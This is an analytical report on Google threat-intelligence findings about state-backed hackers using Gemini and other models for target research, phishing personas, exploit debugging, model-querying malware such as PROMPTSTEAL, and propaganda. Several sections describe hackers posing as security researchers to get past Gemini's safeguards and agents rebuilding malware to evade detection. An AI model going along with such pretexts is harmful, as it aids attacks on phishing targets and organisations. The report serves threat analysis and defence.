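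The closest link GTIG found between research done with Gemini and an attack involves UNC6418, a cluster that used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account credentials. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

The accounts were the same, so coincidence is unlikely. Gemini's contribution is less clear. GTIG did not report whether Gemini supplied the addresses or the hackers already had them and wanted to know more about the people they belonged to. A chatbot that draws on public pages is far more likely to find someone's address than their password. GTIG also did not say whether Gemini helped write the messages or whether anyone fell for them.

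GTIG has not attributed UNC6418 to any government. The group's targets would interest a state, and Russia is the obvious guess, but the targets alone are not enough to identify a sponsor. So while the case is good evidence that hackers use Gemini to prepare attacks, it is weaker evidence that governments do.

GTIG places TEMP.Hex in China. Infosecurity Magazine says other organisations call the group Mustang Panda, Twill Typhoon or Earth Preta. The group researched people in Pakistan and soon afterwards included "similar targets" there in its campaign. GTIG reported that the group also used Gemini and other AI tools to collect data on how separatist organisations in various countries were structured and operated.

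The link between research and attacks is much looser in Pakistan than in UNC6418's case, because GTIG described the same kind of people being researched and attacked, not necessarily the same individuals. A group that researched one Pakistani official and then attacked a colleague would fit that description. GTIG reported no attack on the separatist organisations. That research may have been ordinary intelligence work, since a government might want to understand such organisations for its own purposes.

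The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* made the link look firmer than it was. It quoted GTIG on the similar targets in Pakistan but left out the first half of the sentence, in which GTIG wrote that it had not seen direct targeting.

GTIG repeated its argument that language models let hackers work faster and pursue more targets, but again published no figures that would test it.

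### How APT42 prepared its approaches

GTIG's account of the Iranian group APT42 has more detail on the preparation but does not link it to a particular attack. GTIG's two earlier reports described the group using Gemini to write and translate phishing messages. By late 2025, the group was also using Gemini for much of the work that came before writing them.

APT42 asked Gemini to find the official email addresses of particular organisations. It researched potential business partners to find a credible reason to get in touch. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and used the model to create a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond.

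The biography matters because a stranger needs a plausible reason to write to the target. Suppose the target is a retired diplomat who served in Oman and now advises a charity. A hacker could claim to be organising a panel on Gulf shipping, and a model can suggest a dozen such personas in a minute. A hacker could also come up with them by reading the biography carefully, but would need to know something about the diplomat's professional world.

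APT42 also used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages and to explain phrases and references that a non-native speaker might miss. This helps with writing the first message, and even more with answering the target's reply. If a British professor writes that she is "snowed under until the vivas are over", the hacker has to understand this before replying in character.

According to The Record, APT42 has sent phishing emails to Israeli journalists, cybersecurity professionals and computer science professors. Many people in these jobs have public biographies and regularly hear from strangers, which makes them easier to study and approach. North Korea's UNC2970, which poses as a corporate recruiter, used Gemini for similar research, looking up job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. GTIG's John Hultquist told The Record that Iran and North Korea were early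 to use AI to deceive people, while Chinese groups were developing uses for AI agents.

GTIG wrote that AI models, including Gemini, had "significantly" augmented APT42's research and deception, but gave no success rate or other measure of this.

### Conversations before the attack

In a simple phishing attack, the first message contains the harmful link or file. GTIG uses the term "rapport-building phishing" for a slower method, in which the attacker adopts a false persona, exchanges several believable messages with the victim, and sends the link or file only after gaining their trust. The attacker has to remember what the persona has already said and keep answering in the right tone, which is a lot of work, but a language model can do much of it.

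Hackers can also use models to remove some of the signs that people have relied on to recognise phishing. Hackers who wrote in a second language often made grammatical mistakes, used stiff phrases or missed cultural references, which a careful reader could notice. A model corrects such errors in seconds and can imitate the professional tone of the organisation the hacker is impersonating.

Phishing attacks still leave other signs, because they involve more than text. In October 2026, *UAT-11985* (Chen, 2026) described a campaign against people affiliated with Taiwanese research organisations. The attackers posed as reputable academic and policy institutions and used AI-assisted lures about public events, much as APT42 has done with invitations. The lures led to an "adversary-in-the-middle" attack, in which a fake sign-in page passes what the victim types to the real service and captures the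 resulting access. However well a model writes the invitation, the fake page still has a web address that isn't Google's.

GTIG described rapport-building phishing in general terms. It reported that APT42 used Gemini for personas and translation, but did not report that Gemini conversed with any victim. APT42 may have pasted victims' replies into Gemini and asked what to write next, which would fit its requests for help with unfamiliar phrases, but a person would still have been running the conversation.

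*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gives some idea of whether a model could win a target's trust on its own. Over seven days, 22 people talked to two partners. The researchers told them that both partners were human, but one was a language model that imitated the way people text. The participants trusted the model more than the human and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human.

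That result comes from a small sample. Impersonating a think-tank researcher to a defence expert is probably harder than having a friendly conversation with a volunteer, since the expert may know the researcher's colleagues and can check the story by phone.

### Experiments with model-written phishing

Google called the phishing "super-realistic" in a short public notice, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*. GTIG did not measure how well it worked. Academic researchers have tested their own phishing messages by sending harmless emails to students and university staff and counting how many people clicked the link.

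In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person or small group. They recruited 101 people on and around university campuses, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the group that received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. In the group that received an email written by human experts, 54% did. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual message. The click rate was 54% when the tool worked alone and 56% when a person checked and corrected its work.

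The model and the experts tied, but the comparison was not quite fair because the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, about joining a research project, while the model tailored each message to its recipient. Each group also had only about 25 people, so one more click would raise a result by four percentage points. A journal published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same number of participants and the same rates, so the later date does not mean there was a second test.

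The study's figures on time are more relevant to GTIG's claim about speed. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target when they did the tool's job by hand for four targets. Checking and correcting the tool's work took less than three minutes, and a fully automatic email cost about four cents. The tool found accurate and useful information for 88% of participants and profiled the wrong person for 4%.

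Models seemed to be catching up with people quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, emails by GPT-4 had done much worse than emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules.

The models looked less effective in the largest test of personalised phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,741 employees of a German university that regularly sends its staff practice phishing emails. For 3,310 of them, small models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote personalised emails, using the first five web pages returned by a search for the person's email address. A senior researcher wrote another 100 by hand, with five minutes to research and two to write each one. Everyone else received a generic email written by either a person or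 a model.

| Experiment | People | Generic email | Expert's email | Model's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 4.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

The researcher who spent seven minutes on each email did much better than the models. Only 99 of the researcher's emails arrived, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

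Fluent writing alone made no difference. The model's generic email got 3.7%, slightly less than the human one. The personalised emails did better because they fitted their recipients. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) similarly notes that a model's message still has to suit the recipient's work and avoid details that expose the story as false. If so, the research TEMP.Hex and APT42 did with Gemini may have helped them more than polished prose.

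Czybik and colleagues overstate the effect of personalisation by models when they report that it almost tripled the click rate. Only people with information about them online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less often. Among people with such information, generic emails had click rates of 6.0% when a model wrote them and 4.7% when a person did. The models' personalised emails had a little less than twice those rates. The researchers' exact ratio, 2.74, also seems to include the handwritten emails. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives a ratio of 2.4.

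Personalised emails had almost no advantage among people with the longest profiles. Of these people, 6.3% clicked on a personalised email and between 5% and 6% clicked on a generic one, although the generic figures are based on only ten clicks. When profiles were long, the models tended to paraphrase and stray from the subject instead of using specific details. The kind of well-known professor or policy expert that APT42 targets would probably fall into this group. But Gemini is much more capable than the small models in the trial, and APT42's hackers can choose the details themselves.

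The trial's conditions could have raised or lowered the rates. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful. The researchers also had the emails bypass the spam filter, but this may have made little difference, since the university's defences caught only one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers did expose to them.

Some other tests asked people what they would do instead of observing their behavior. Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reported that AI-written messages fooled people 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones. But the participants had ranked the messages by how convincing they were. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), which appears to describe the same study, calls it a pilot with 25 targets and refers to "intended" clicks. People may respond differently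 to a real message on a busy day.

The low cost of an automatic email matters less to a state-backed group than to a criminal who wants to reach thousands of people. At seven minutes per email, one skilled writer could approach 50 carefully chosen experts in about six hours. APT42's harder problem is sounding convincing in English or Hebrew. These trials did not test that, because their human writers were specialists who did not have to pass as native speakers of an unfamiliar language. A more relevant test would have Iranian hackers write to the same kinds of people with and without Gemini. APT42 may gain more from a model than those specialists would, since the model can make up for its hackers' lack of fluency.

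## February 2026: writing code, testing vulnerabilities and troubleshooting

Four of the groups in the February 2026 report used Gemini for technical work in the last months of 2025: APT31, UNC795 and APT41 from China, and APT42 from Iran. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) gave each group a short description and a chart of its requests by attack stage. GTIG described what the hackers wanted much more clearly than what Gemini gave them.

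### APT31's testing plans for American targets

APT31 used Gemini during reconnaissance, while looking for weaknesses in specific targets in the United States. The group wanted Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and write plans for testing those targets, and invented a scenario to make this look legitimate. GTIG wrote that APT31 used "an expert cybersecurity persona", which could mean that the hackers claimed to be experts or that they told Gemini to answer as an expert. In the example GTIG published, the user claimed to be a security researcher.

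The requests covered three subjects. *Remote code execution* means running commands on someone else's computer over a network, which can give an attacker control of the machine. *SQL injection* works on websites that fail to separate what visitors type from the commands the site sends to its database. An attacker can enter text that changes a command and makes the database reveal or alter records. A *web application firewall* is a filter in front of a website that blocks requests resembling attacks. APT31 asked how to get past these firewalls and had Gemini analyse the results of SQL injection tests.

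Analysing test results is slow. A scanning program sends a website thousands of slightly different requests and records every response. Most responses are irrelevant, and many apparent flaws are false alarms. If a team scanned 20 websites and got 500 results from each, one person spending a minute on each result would need about four working weeks to read them all. If a model could pick out the 200 most promising, the same person could check those in an afternoon. The model would probably miss some real flaws, but an attacker needs only one that works.

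Hired security testers do the same work, and GTIG acknowledged that APT31's activity made it hard to tell a routine security assessment from reconnaissance for an attack.

In one case, APT31 claimed to be trying out Hexstrike, an open-source tool that connects a language model to security-testing programs. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. A model connected this way can start a scan rather than just suggest one, then read the results and choose what to run next. GTIG thought the hackers might have invented their story to get Gemini to write prompts for such tests. GTIG also found Hexstrike among the components of Xanthorox, a criminal service that advertised its own custom AI but ran on Gemini and other companies' models.

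GTIG did not name the American targets or describe Gemini's answers. If the test results were real, someone had already probed the targets' websites, which goes beyond research. But GTIG did not say who ran the tests, whether APT31 ever used Hexstrike against anyone, or whether it broke into any of the targets. GTIG described Gemini only as analysing the techniques, but The Record wrote that the group had asked Gemini to "trial out bypass techniques" against the targets, which makes it sound as though Gemini was attacking them.

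### UNC795, a regular user

UNC795 used Gemini "multiple days a week" throughout the attack lifecycle to fix its code, do research and build tools for breaking into networks. GTIG did not report how often the other three groups used it. According to The Hacker News (2026), UNC795's tools included web shells and scanners for web servers that run PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attackers use scanners to find servers worth attacking and web shells to keep control of them afterwards. FIR Risk's *E79* (2026), a security newsletter that summarised Google's findings, also lists reconnaissance and command and control among the group's uses.

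Some of this activity triggered Gemini's safety systems. GTIG wrote that Gemini "did not comply with the actor's attempts to create policy-violating capabilities". This is the clearest statement about refusals in any of the four cases, but it covers only requests that broke Google's rules. GTIG did not list those requests. Gemini may, for example, have refused to write a web shell but still explained why PHP code was failing. The group probably got considerable help, since people seldom return to a chatbot several days a week if it keeps refusing their requests.

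UNC795 also tried to build a tool that used AI to audit code for flaws. Software companies audit code to fix it, and Google has an AI agent, Big Sleep, that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities. A hacking group could use an auditing tool to find faults in its own malware or ways into software that its targets use. The second use would be more serious because it could uncover a zero-day, a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't yet know about. GTIG did not report which code the group wanted to audit, how much of the tool Gemini helped to build, or whether the tool found any flaws.

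News outlets disagreed about which country UNC795 works from. GTIG, The Record and The Hacker News place it in China, but CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* attributed the same "multiple days a week" habit to a North Korean group. Google does not appear to have changed its attribution, since its report carries no correction notice and McCann's (2026) *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google’s AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant* attributed the work to a Chinese group on the day the report came out.

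McCann's article also contains an error, because it says TEMP.Hex used expert personas alongside APT31, which GTIG did not report. But the other accounts agree, so CyberScoop most likely made a mistake. CyberScoop's previous example was a North Korean group, UNC2970, and the North Korean label may have carried over to the next sentence. Google shared the report directly with at least one outlet, so an early copy could have contained a different attribution, but there is no evidence of one.

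### APT41 and other people's tools

In August 2025, APT41 had asked for help with its own control software. The later activity, which GTIG considered only "likely" to be APT41's, also involved other people's software. Several times, the user gave Gemini the README of an open-source tool, which introduces the program and explains how to install and run it, and asked it to explain what the tool did and give examples of when to use it.

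Asking these beginner's questions doesn't show that the group lacked skill. Even an expert has used only a few of the thousands of open-source security tools, many of which are poorly documented. Asking for a summary and some examples is a quick way to decide whether a tool is worth trying. If the README was in English, the explanation would also have helped a reader who was more comfortable in Chinese.

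The user also had Gemini translate code from one programming language into another. A hacker might do this because the original won't run on the victim's computer, or because the team's other tools use a different language. Programmers do it for the same reasons, and models do this tedious work well. The Hacker News adds that the group used Gemini to find and fix faults in exploit code.

GTIG wrote that all this sped up the development and deployment of malicious tools. Explaining and translating tools is mostly preparation for an attack, while fixing an exploit is closer to the break-in itself. GTIG did not name the tools, measure the speedup, or report any attack in which the group used the results. It also did not say which requests, if any, Gemini declined.

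### Why troubleshooting matters during an intrusion

GTIG described APT41's troubleshooting as "real-time". An example from ordinary system administration shows why this is useful. Suppose an administrator is moving a public library's catalogue to a new server at two in the morning, and the catalogue program fails to start and displays an unfamiliar error message. The cause might be a missing file, a wrong password or a setting that changed between versions. The manual probably covers all three, but the administrator would have to search its 400 pages to find them.

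The administrator can paste the message and the settings into a chatbot, try the first suggestion, report what happened and get another. If this takes ten minutes instead of three hours, the catalogue works when the library opens, even though the administrator has learned nothing that was not in the manual.

An intruder faces the same kind of problem in worse conditions. The administrator chose the new server, could practise on it and can call the supplier's support line. An intruder may not know what software the victim runs until after getting in. The intruder may also have less time, because failed commands can leave records that a defender may notice, and the victim may change a password or install a fix at any moment. CyberScoop described hackers turning to Gemini when they "got stuck during an operation", which is when a quick answer would be most useful.

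How much a group gains from Gemini depends on who else it can ask. A large state-backed team may have its own database specialist, in which case Gemini saves it a little time, while a small team working at night may have nobody else to ask. Bad advice is also riskier for an intruder than for the library, because a command that crashes a server can prompt the victim's IT staff to inspect the machine.

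GTIG did not say whether APT41 was inside anyone's network when it asked for this help. "Real-time" could equally mean that the group was testing a tool before using it.

### APT42's programming projects

GTIG wrote that APT42, which also used Gemini to prepare phishing approaches, treated the model as "an engineering platform". While developing new malware and other tools, the group used Gemini to generate code, debug its programs and research how to exploit vulnerabilities.

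The Hacker News identified three of the projects, and the newsletter FIR Risk added a fourth, the screen-mirroring program. The evidence for the fourth is weaker because FIR Risk was summarising Google's work and did not investigate the group. GTIG does not say what each project was for, so the uses in the table are inferences from what such programs normally do.

| Project | Possible use in an attack |
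|---|---|
| Program for collecting information from Google Maps | Reconnaissance: compiling names, addresses and phone numbers of organisations |
| System for managing SIM cards | Preparation: running many phone numbers, for example to register accounts or send messages |
| Research on published exploit code for WinRAR, a program that opens compressed files | Initial compromise: attacking someone who opens a file |
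| Hidden screen-mirroring program for Windows | Post-compromise: watching what a victim does |

The WinRAR research fits APT42's usual methods particularly well. The group works hard to gain its targets' trust, and someone who trusts the sender is more likely to open an attached file. APT42 was studying proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. Researchers often publish such code so that defenders can test their systems. Turning it into a reliable attack takes more work, and GTIG did not report that APT42 managed to do so.

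The first two projects would look harmless to almost anyone, since marketing companies collect business listings and companies with fleets of connected devices manage thousands of SIM cards. The screen-mirroring program is harder to excuse because FIR Risk describes it as covert, and a legitimate support tool normally notifies users when someone is watching.

### Early interest in AI agents

GTIG saw signs in this activity that hackers wanted to use AI agents, and gave two examples: prompting Gemini with an expert persona and trying to build a code-auditing tool. The persona is weak evidence because it is only a way of wording a request, which a person can type into a chatbot and then do everything else by hand. The auditing tool is more relevant, but a simple version might send each file to a model and print the replies without using an agent. GTIG said only that the tool "likely" demonstrated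 an interest in agents.

APT31's mention of Hexstrike is better evidence, since the software is designed to let a model operate other tools. But the mention comes from a hacker's own account of what they were doing, which GTIG considered fabricated. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that some state-backed groups had "started toying with AI agents", which fairly describes APT31 if the group really ran Hexstrike.

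GTIG wrote that it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". The sentence is about AutoGPT, a tool advertised as offering autonomous agents, so it may refer only to that tool's capabilities. If GTIG meant agents in general, the statement was already out of date for hacking as a whole, because three months earlier Anthropic had disclosed the espionage campaign involving Claude.

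CyberScoop contrasted the two companies' findings and suggested that hackers might still be struggling to automate their attacks. GTIG's John Hultquist told the outlet that some espionage groups may instead be choosing not to. An agent can try far more things in an hour than a person can, but each attempt may leave a trace. A spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for two years has more to lose from being detected than a criminal who wants to rob a company this week. Hultquist believed that AI would, on average, help small criminal groups more than state-backed ones.

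This argument is strongest for the stages after a break-in, when a group can lose its access if it is noticed. It applies less to studying published code for flaws, which a group can do on its own computers without touching the victim's network. A preference for stealth would therefore not have been a reason for UNC795 to avoid its auditing tool.

By May 2026, GTIG had analysed a suspected Chinese group's use of Hexstrike against a Japanese technology company.

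### How Google responded

Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with all four groups. It also strengthened Gemini's safeguards so the model could refuse such requests in future, which implies that it had not always refused them before.

Steve Miller, who leads GTIG's work on AI threats, told The Hacker News that hackers who run into safeguards experiment with ways around them, and that these attempts "are not always successful", which implies that some succeed. He added that Gemini was getting better at recognising "persona-based tricks", but gave no figures.

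GTIG wrote that the groups' activity had triggered safety responses, and that Google then took "additional, broader action" against their campaigns "based on their operational security failures". An operational security failure is a mistake that reveals something a group needs to keep secret. GTIG did not say which of the four groups had made these mistakes, what they had revealed or what action Google took.

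The wording is almost identical to GTIG's November 2025 account of MuddyWater, where it described a specific mistake, in which the hackers revealed their own control server. GTIG may have reused the sentence for a group of cases that it fit less well. But similar mistakes would not be surprising, since UNC795 and APT41 both asked Gemini to fix their code.

A provider that learns this much from a hacker's requests has a reason to let them continue for a while. Closing the account immediately ends the help, but it also tells the group that Google has found it and cuts off information about the group's targets. GTIG did not report how long it had known about UNC795 before acting. The report's detail about the group's weekly habits does not prove that anyone was watching at the time, because Google could have reconstructed those habits from old records after identifying the group.

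## Russian groups and propaganda operations, 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) listed Russia alongside China, Iran and North Korea as countries whose hackers had used AI in late 2025. But GTIG did not name a Russian group using Gemini in any of the report's hacking cases. The closest case is UNC6418, the unattributed cluster whose phishing campaign focused on Ukraine. GTIG did name Russia in the report's section on information operations, which are coordinated, deceptive attempts to influence an audience.

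The list refers to AI in general, so GTIG may have meant Russian use of other models. Some news outlets missed this distinction. Tom's Hardware said in a headline that state hackers from China, Russia and Iran were using Gemini at every stage of their attacks. GTIG had published cases from China and Iran to support that, but none from Russia.

### A few requests about existing malware

GTIG's January 2025 account is still the clearest evidence of Russian hackers using Gemini, but that evidence is limited. GTIG counted three Russian groups and described harmful requests from only one. That group asked Gemini to rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language, add encryption to some code and explain how a piece of public malware worked.

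Rewriting known malware can help it get past security products that detect the original, and encryption can hide what a program stores or sends. But all three requests started from existing code, and a competent programmer could have done the work without a chatbot. GTIG did not report whether Gemini helped or whether the group used the results against anyone.

In a November 2025 report, GTIG named North Korea, Iran and China, but not Russia, as states whose hackers were still misusing Gemini. The report included a Russian case, but those hackers used a different model.

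### PROMPTSTEAL: malware that asked a model for commands

In June 2025, GTIG identified PROMPTSTEAL, malware that APT28 used against Ukraine. CERT-UA, Ukraine's national cyberattack response team, calls it LAMEHUG. It was the first malware GTIG had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. While the victim followed its steps for making a picture, the program secretly requested commands through the Hugging Face platform from Qwen, an open model developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. The commands were meant to collect information about the computer and copy documents from the folders where people usually keep them. PROMPTSTEAL ran whatever commands it received without checking them and sent the results to the hackers' server.

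Spyware has collected the same things for decades, but getting the commands from a model was new. The model may also word the commands differently each time, which makes them even harder for security products to recognise.

The design also has weaknesses. The requests to the model are fixed, so defenders can look for those instead. GTIG thought PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face, so cancelling them would stop it from working. A wrong answer from the model could also make the theft fail. GTIG found newer versions that were harder to analyse and communicated with the hackers differently, so APT28 evidently thought the idea was worth pursuing. GTIG did not report how many computers the malware infected or what it stole.

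### CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM: AI-written filler

In May 2026, GTIG described two more malware families that Russia-linked hackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. This time the hackers used a model while preparing the malware, to write harmless filler code that makes a malicious program look more like ordinary software. GTIG did not name the hackers or the model.

LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, contains 32 pieces of code that check whether the computer is on daylight saving time. The download does not depend on the result, but the checks help the program look routine because an office administrator's script might also check the clock settings.

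The hackers left comments, the notes programmers write to explain code, in CANFAIL's filler, where any analyst who opened the source code could read them. Some of the comments stated that particular blocks of code were not used. GTIG concluded that a model had written the comments and that the hackers had probably asked for a large amount of inactive code as a disguise.

The evidence of AI use is weaker for LONGSTREAM, because GTIG inferred AI use from the amount and type of filler. A simple program could have repeated the daylight saving check 32 times.

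Hackers were padding malware with useless code long before chatbots. GTIG classified both cases under "junk code insertion", an existing entry in MITRE ATT&CK. A model can quickly write filler that looks more like real software than random padding does. That would make the disguise easier to produce and perhaps more effective, but GTIG did not test whether it got past any security products.

### Why Google sees so little Russian use

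In January 2025, GTIG could only guess why Russian groups used Gemini so little. One suggestion was that they preferred another Western model, and a different AI company has since provided good evidence for that.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a Russian espionage actor that had used Anthropic's model Claude throughout its operations. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 and wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for APT29, the group behind the SolarWinds compromise.

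GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It was especially interested in Ukrainian officials and companies that make drones or drone parts. It used AI to build lists of phishing targets, run parts of the intrusions and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt the program until the product no longer recognised it.

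This goes far beyond anything GTIG has published about Russian hackers and Gemini. It also counts against the idea that Russian spies avoid Western AI services for fear of monitoring, since GTG-20006 relied heavily on Claude, which an American company hosts. The group may also have used Gemini, but it has a reason to stay with Claude because it has built its working methods around it.

| Possible reason for low visible use of Gemini | Evidence |
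|---|---|
| Russian groups use other Western models | Good: APT28 used OpenAI's models by early 2024, and GTG-20006 used Claude |
| They use open models | Good for one group: APT28's malware relied on Qwen |
| They run models on their own machines | Slight: Russian propagandists, not hackers, researched how to build chatbots |
| They use Russian AI products | None from GTIG |
| They avoid Western platforms | Mostly against: GTG-20006 used Claude, and APT28's malware used Hugging Face, a US-based platform |
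| They conceal their Gemini use better | Indirect: APT28 probably used stolen credentials on Hugging Face |
| They make less use of AI | Mostly against: several Russia-linked operations used it |

Better concealment is the hardest of these to rule out, because GTIG can count only the accounts it can link to a group. If APT28 had used stolen credentials to send Gemini requests like PROMPTSTEAL's, they would have come from victims' computers under other people's accounts, and GTIG might not have linked them to the group. There is no evidence that APT28 did so. In May 2026, GTIG described hackers automating sign-ups and pooling accounts, but the state-linked groups it named, UNC6201 and UNC5673, were Chinese.

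The most likely explanation is that Russian groups use AI a good deal, but mostly outside Gemini. PROMPTSTEAL, CANFAIL and GTG-20006 all fit the assumption of GTIG's John Hultquist, reported by ITPro, that every hacker now uses AI. These few well-documented cases make it unlikely that Russian groups have little interest in AI, but they can't establish how much any of them use it.

### The September and November 2026 reports

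Coverage of GTIG's September 2026 report adds no Russian hacking case involving Gemini. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* mentions Russia among the countries that appeared to back some of the hackers, but its state-linked examples, like those in Ynet's account, come from China and Iran.

GTIG's November report drew more attention to Russia by linking Russian speakers to what its analysts believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish. But GTIG named no group or state, and it based the link on Russian-language comments in the code (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

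Comments like these suggest that their authors spoke Russian, or wanted analysts to think so. They do not connect the authors to the Russian government, because many criminals also speak Russian. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. One of the hackers' scripts deleted web shells that rival attackers had installed, which fits criminals competing for the same servers at least as well as spies.

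The system combined leading commercial models with models that the hackers hosted themselves. Otto does not identify the models, so the case provides no evidence that Russian state hackers used Gemini.

### Propaganda on Gemini in January 2025

Russia is more prominent in GTIG's accounts of propaganda than in its accounts of hacking, although in January 2025 GTIG attributed three quarters of all propaganda groups' prompts to Iran.

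| Country | Groups | Main uses of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8 | Writing, rewriting and translating articles; headlines and social media posts |
| Russia | 4 | Research and translation; rewriting headlines; planning social media campaigns |
| China | 3 | Research on politics, current events and social media platforms |

The Iranian groups often worked from existing material. They translated news-like articles, asked about phrases in them and had Gemini make text sound like a native English speaker's. They also asked it to rewrite a text on immigration and crime in a particular style, draft a report critical of Bahrain and word articles to rank higher in search results. Staff at a newspaper's website might make most of these requests. The groups were deceiving readers about who was publishing the text and why, which Gemini could not have detected from the text alone.

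About half of the Russian activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, a group linked to a Russian consulting firm that works with the government. Another 40% came from people associated with organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin had controlled. Russian propagandists also researched tools for building chatbots and working with language models. GTIG thought this might mean they wanted AI on infrastructure they controlled. If they succeeded, Google would see less of their later work.

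DRAGONBRIDGE accounted for roughly three quarters of the Chinese groups' use of Gemini. GTIG considered it the most prolific propaganda group it tracked, but the group mostly asked Gemini for information, including about politics in the United States and Taiwan. It had Gemini write articles or other content in only a handful of cases.

### Posters, satire and the missing content

By February 2026, GTIG was also reporting on groups from Saudi Arabia. It wrote that these groups, and others from China, Iran and Russia, were producing political satire and propaganda for online use and for physical media such as printed posters. It did not say which country's groups made the posters, what they showed or where they were put up, and it gave no other details about the Saudi activity.

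GTIG saw no evidence that the groups had successfully automated their campaigns, and it had not found any of their Gemini-made content in circulation. It may therefore have known about the posters from requests to design them rather than from seeing them displayed.

In May 2026, GTIG again reported that it had not seen the content in the wild. Some of it may have reached an audience anyway. Google can search the public web for text that Gemini produced, but matches are much harder to find if an operator rewrites a few sentences or translates the article. A search would also miss posts in private chat groups and printed posters.

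GTIG found propaganda online that appeared to be AI-made, but did not trace it to Gemini. In 2024, fake news sites run by the pro-Russian group CopyCop published stories containing text left over from a model, like CANFAIL's comments. The text showed that someone had told the model to rewrite real news articles with a political slant.

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, had long made fake videos carrying the branding of news organisations. In May 2026, GTIG described videos from the campaign that began with genuine footage of a journalist and continued with a montage and a false voiceover in what sounded like the same journalist's voice. GTIG suspected AI voice cloning because the match was so close, but did not name the tool. A viewer who has just seen the real journalist speak has little reason to question the voice that follows.

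GTIG saw the cloned voices as an improvement to the campaign's existing methods. It also noted that propaganda groups in general were using more AI-generated narration and getting better at building their own tools.

### Iran's invented people

The most detailed account of propaganda groups using Gemini since January 2025 again concerns Iran. According to Ynet, GTIG reported in September 2026 that Iranian operators were using language models to write long, precise instructions for image generators. The instructions specified studio lighting, camera angle and skin texture to produce a convincing photograph of a person who did not exist.

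An operator who knows nothing about photography might ask for a picture of a businesswoman and get one that looks artificial. A language model can supply the terms a portrait photographer would use. Gizmodo identifies the model as Gemini and says it set these details "autonomously", but people who make AI images commonly have one model write instructions for another.

The operators also told models to answer as specialists, such as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare, and to work persuasion techniques into the text. An invented analyst, a realistic portrait and a fluent article on oil prices are more useful together than separately. Neither news account reports where the personas appeared or whether anyone believed they were real.

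Operations that used ChatGPT show how such material can reach the public. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian campaign and one Iranian campaign. The Iranian operators planted articles under the names of fake journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators' front was a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America.

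The centre recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was their own work. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and the campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. A search for AI-written text on its website would have missed much of the deception.

### What a breakthrough in propaganda would mean

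GTIG concluded in both February and May 2026 that AI had given propaganda groups no breakthrough capabilities, but it did not explain what would count as one. For a hacking group, a breakthrough might be a new way into a network. A propaganda group can already publish lies in any language if it hires enough writers, so a breakthrough would probably be a much larger output at the same cost or a much greater effect on what people believe.

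*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argued that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether those campaigns change public opinion. GTIG's finding does not resolve that uncertainty, because GTIG can see what propagandists asked Gemini for but cannot observe the readers whose opinions might change.

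GTIG published one result about audiences, but it predates the 2026 studies and concerns tools other than Gemini. DRAGONBRIDGE began using AI-generated news presenters in its YouTube videos as early as 2022 and was still using AI-generated video in 2024. GTIG found that real viewers did not engage with the videos significantly more than before.

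## How much Gemini raised the groups' capabilities: the February 2026 judgment tested

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) called language models "essential tools" for state-backed hackers' technical research, targeting and phishing. It also wrote that it had "not yet observed" these hackers or propaganda groups "achieving breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

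Both claims are narrower than they sound. GTIG did not call the models essential for breaking into a network or stealing data, and "not yet observed" does not rule out a breakthrough that GTIG didn't see.

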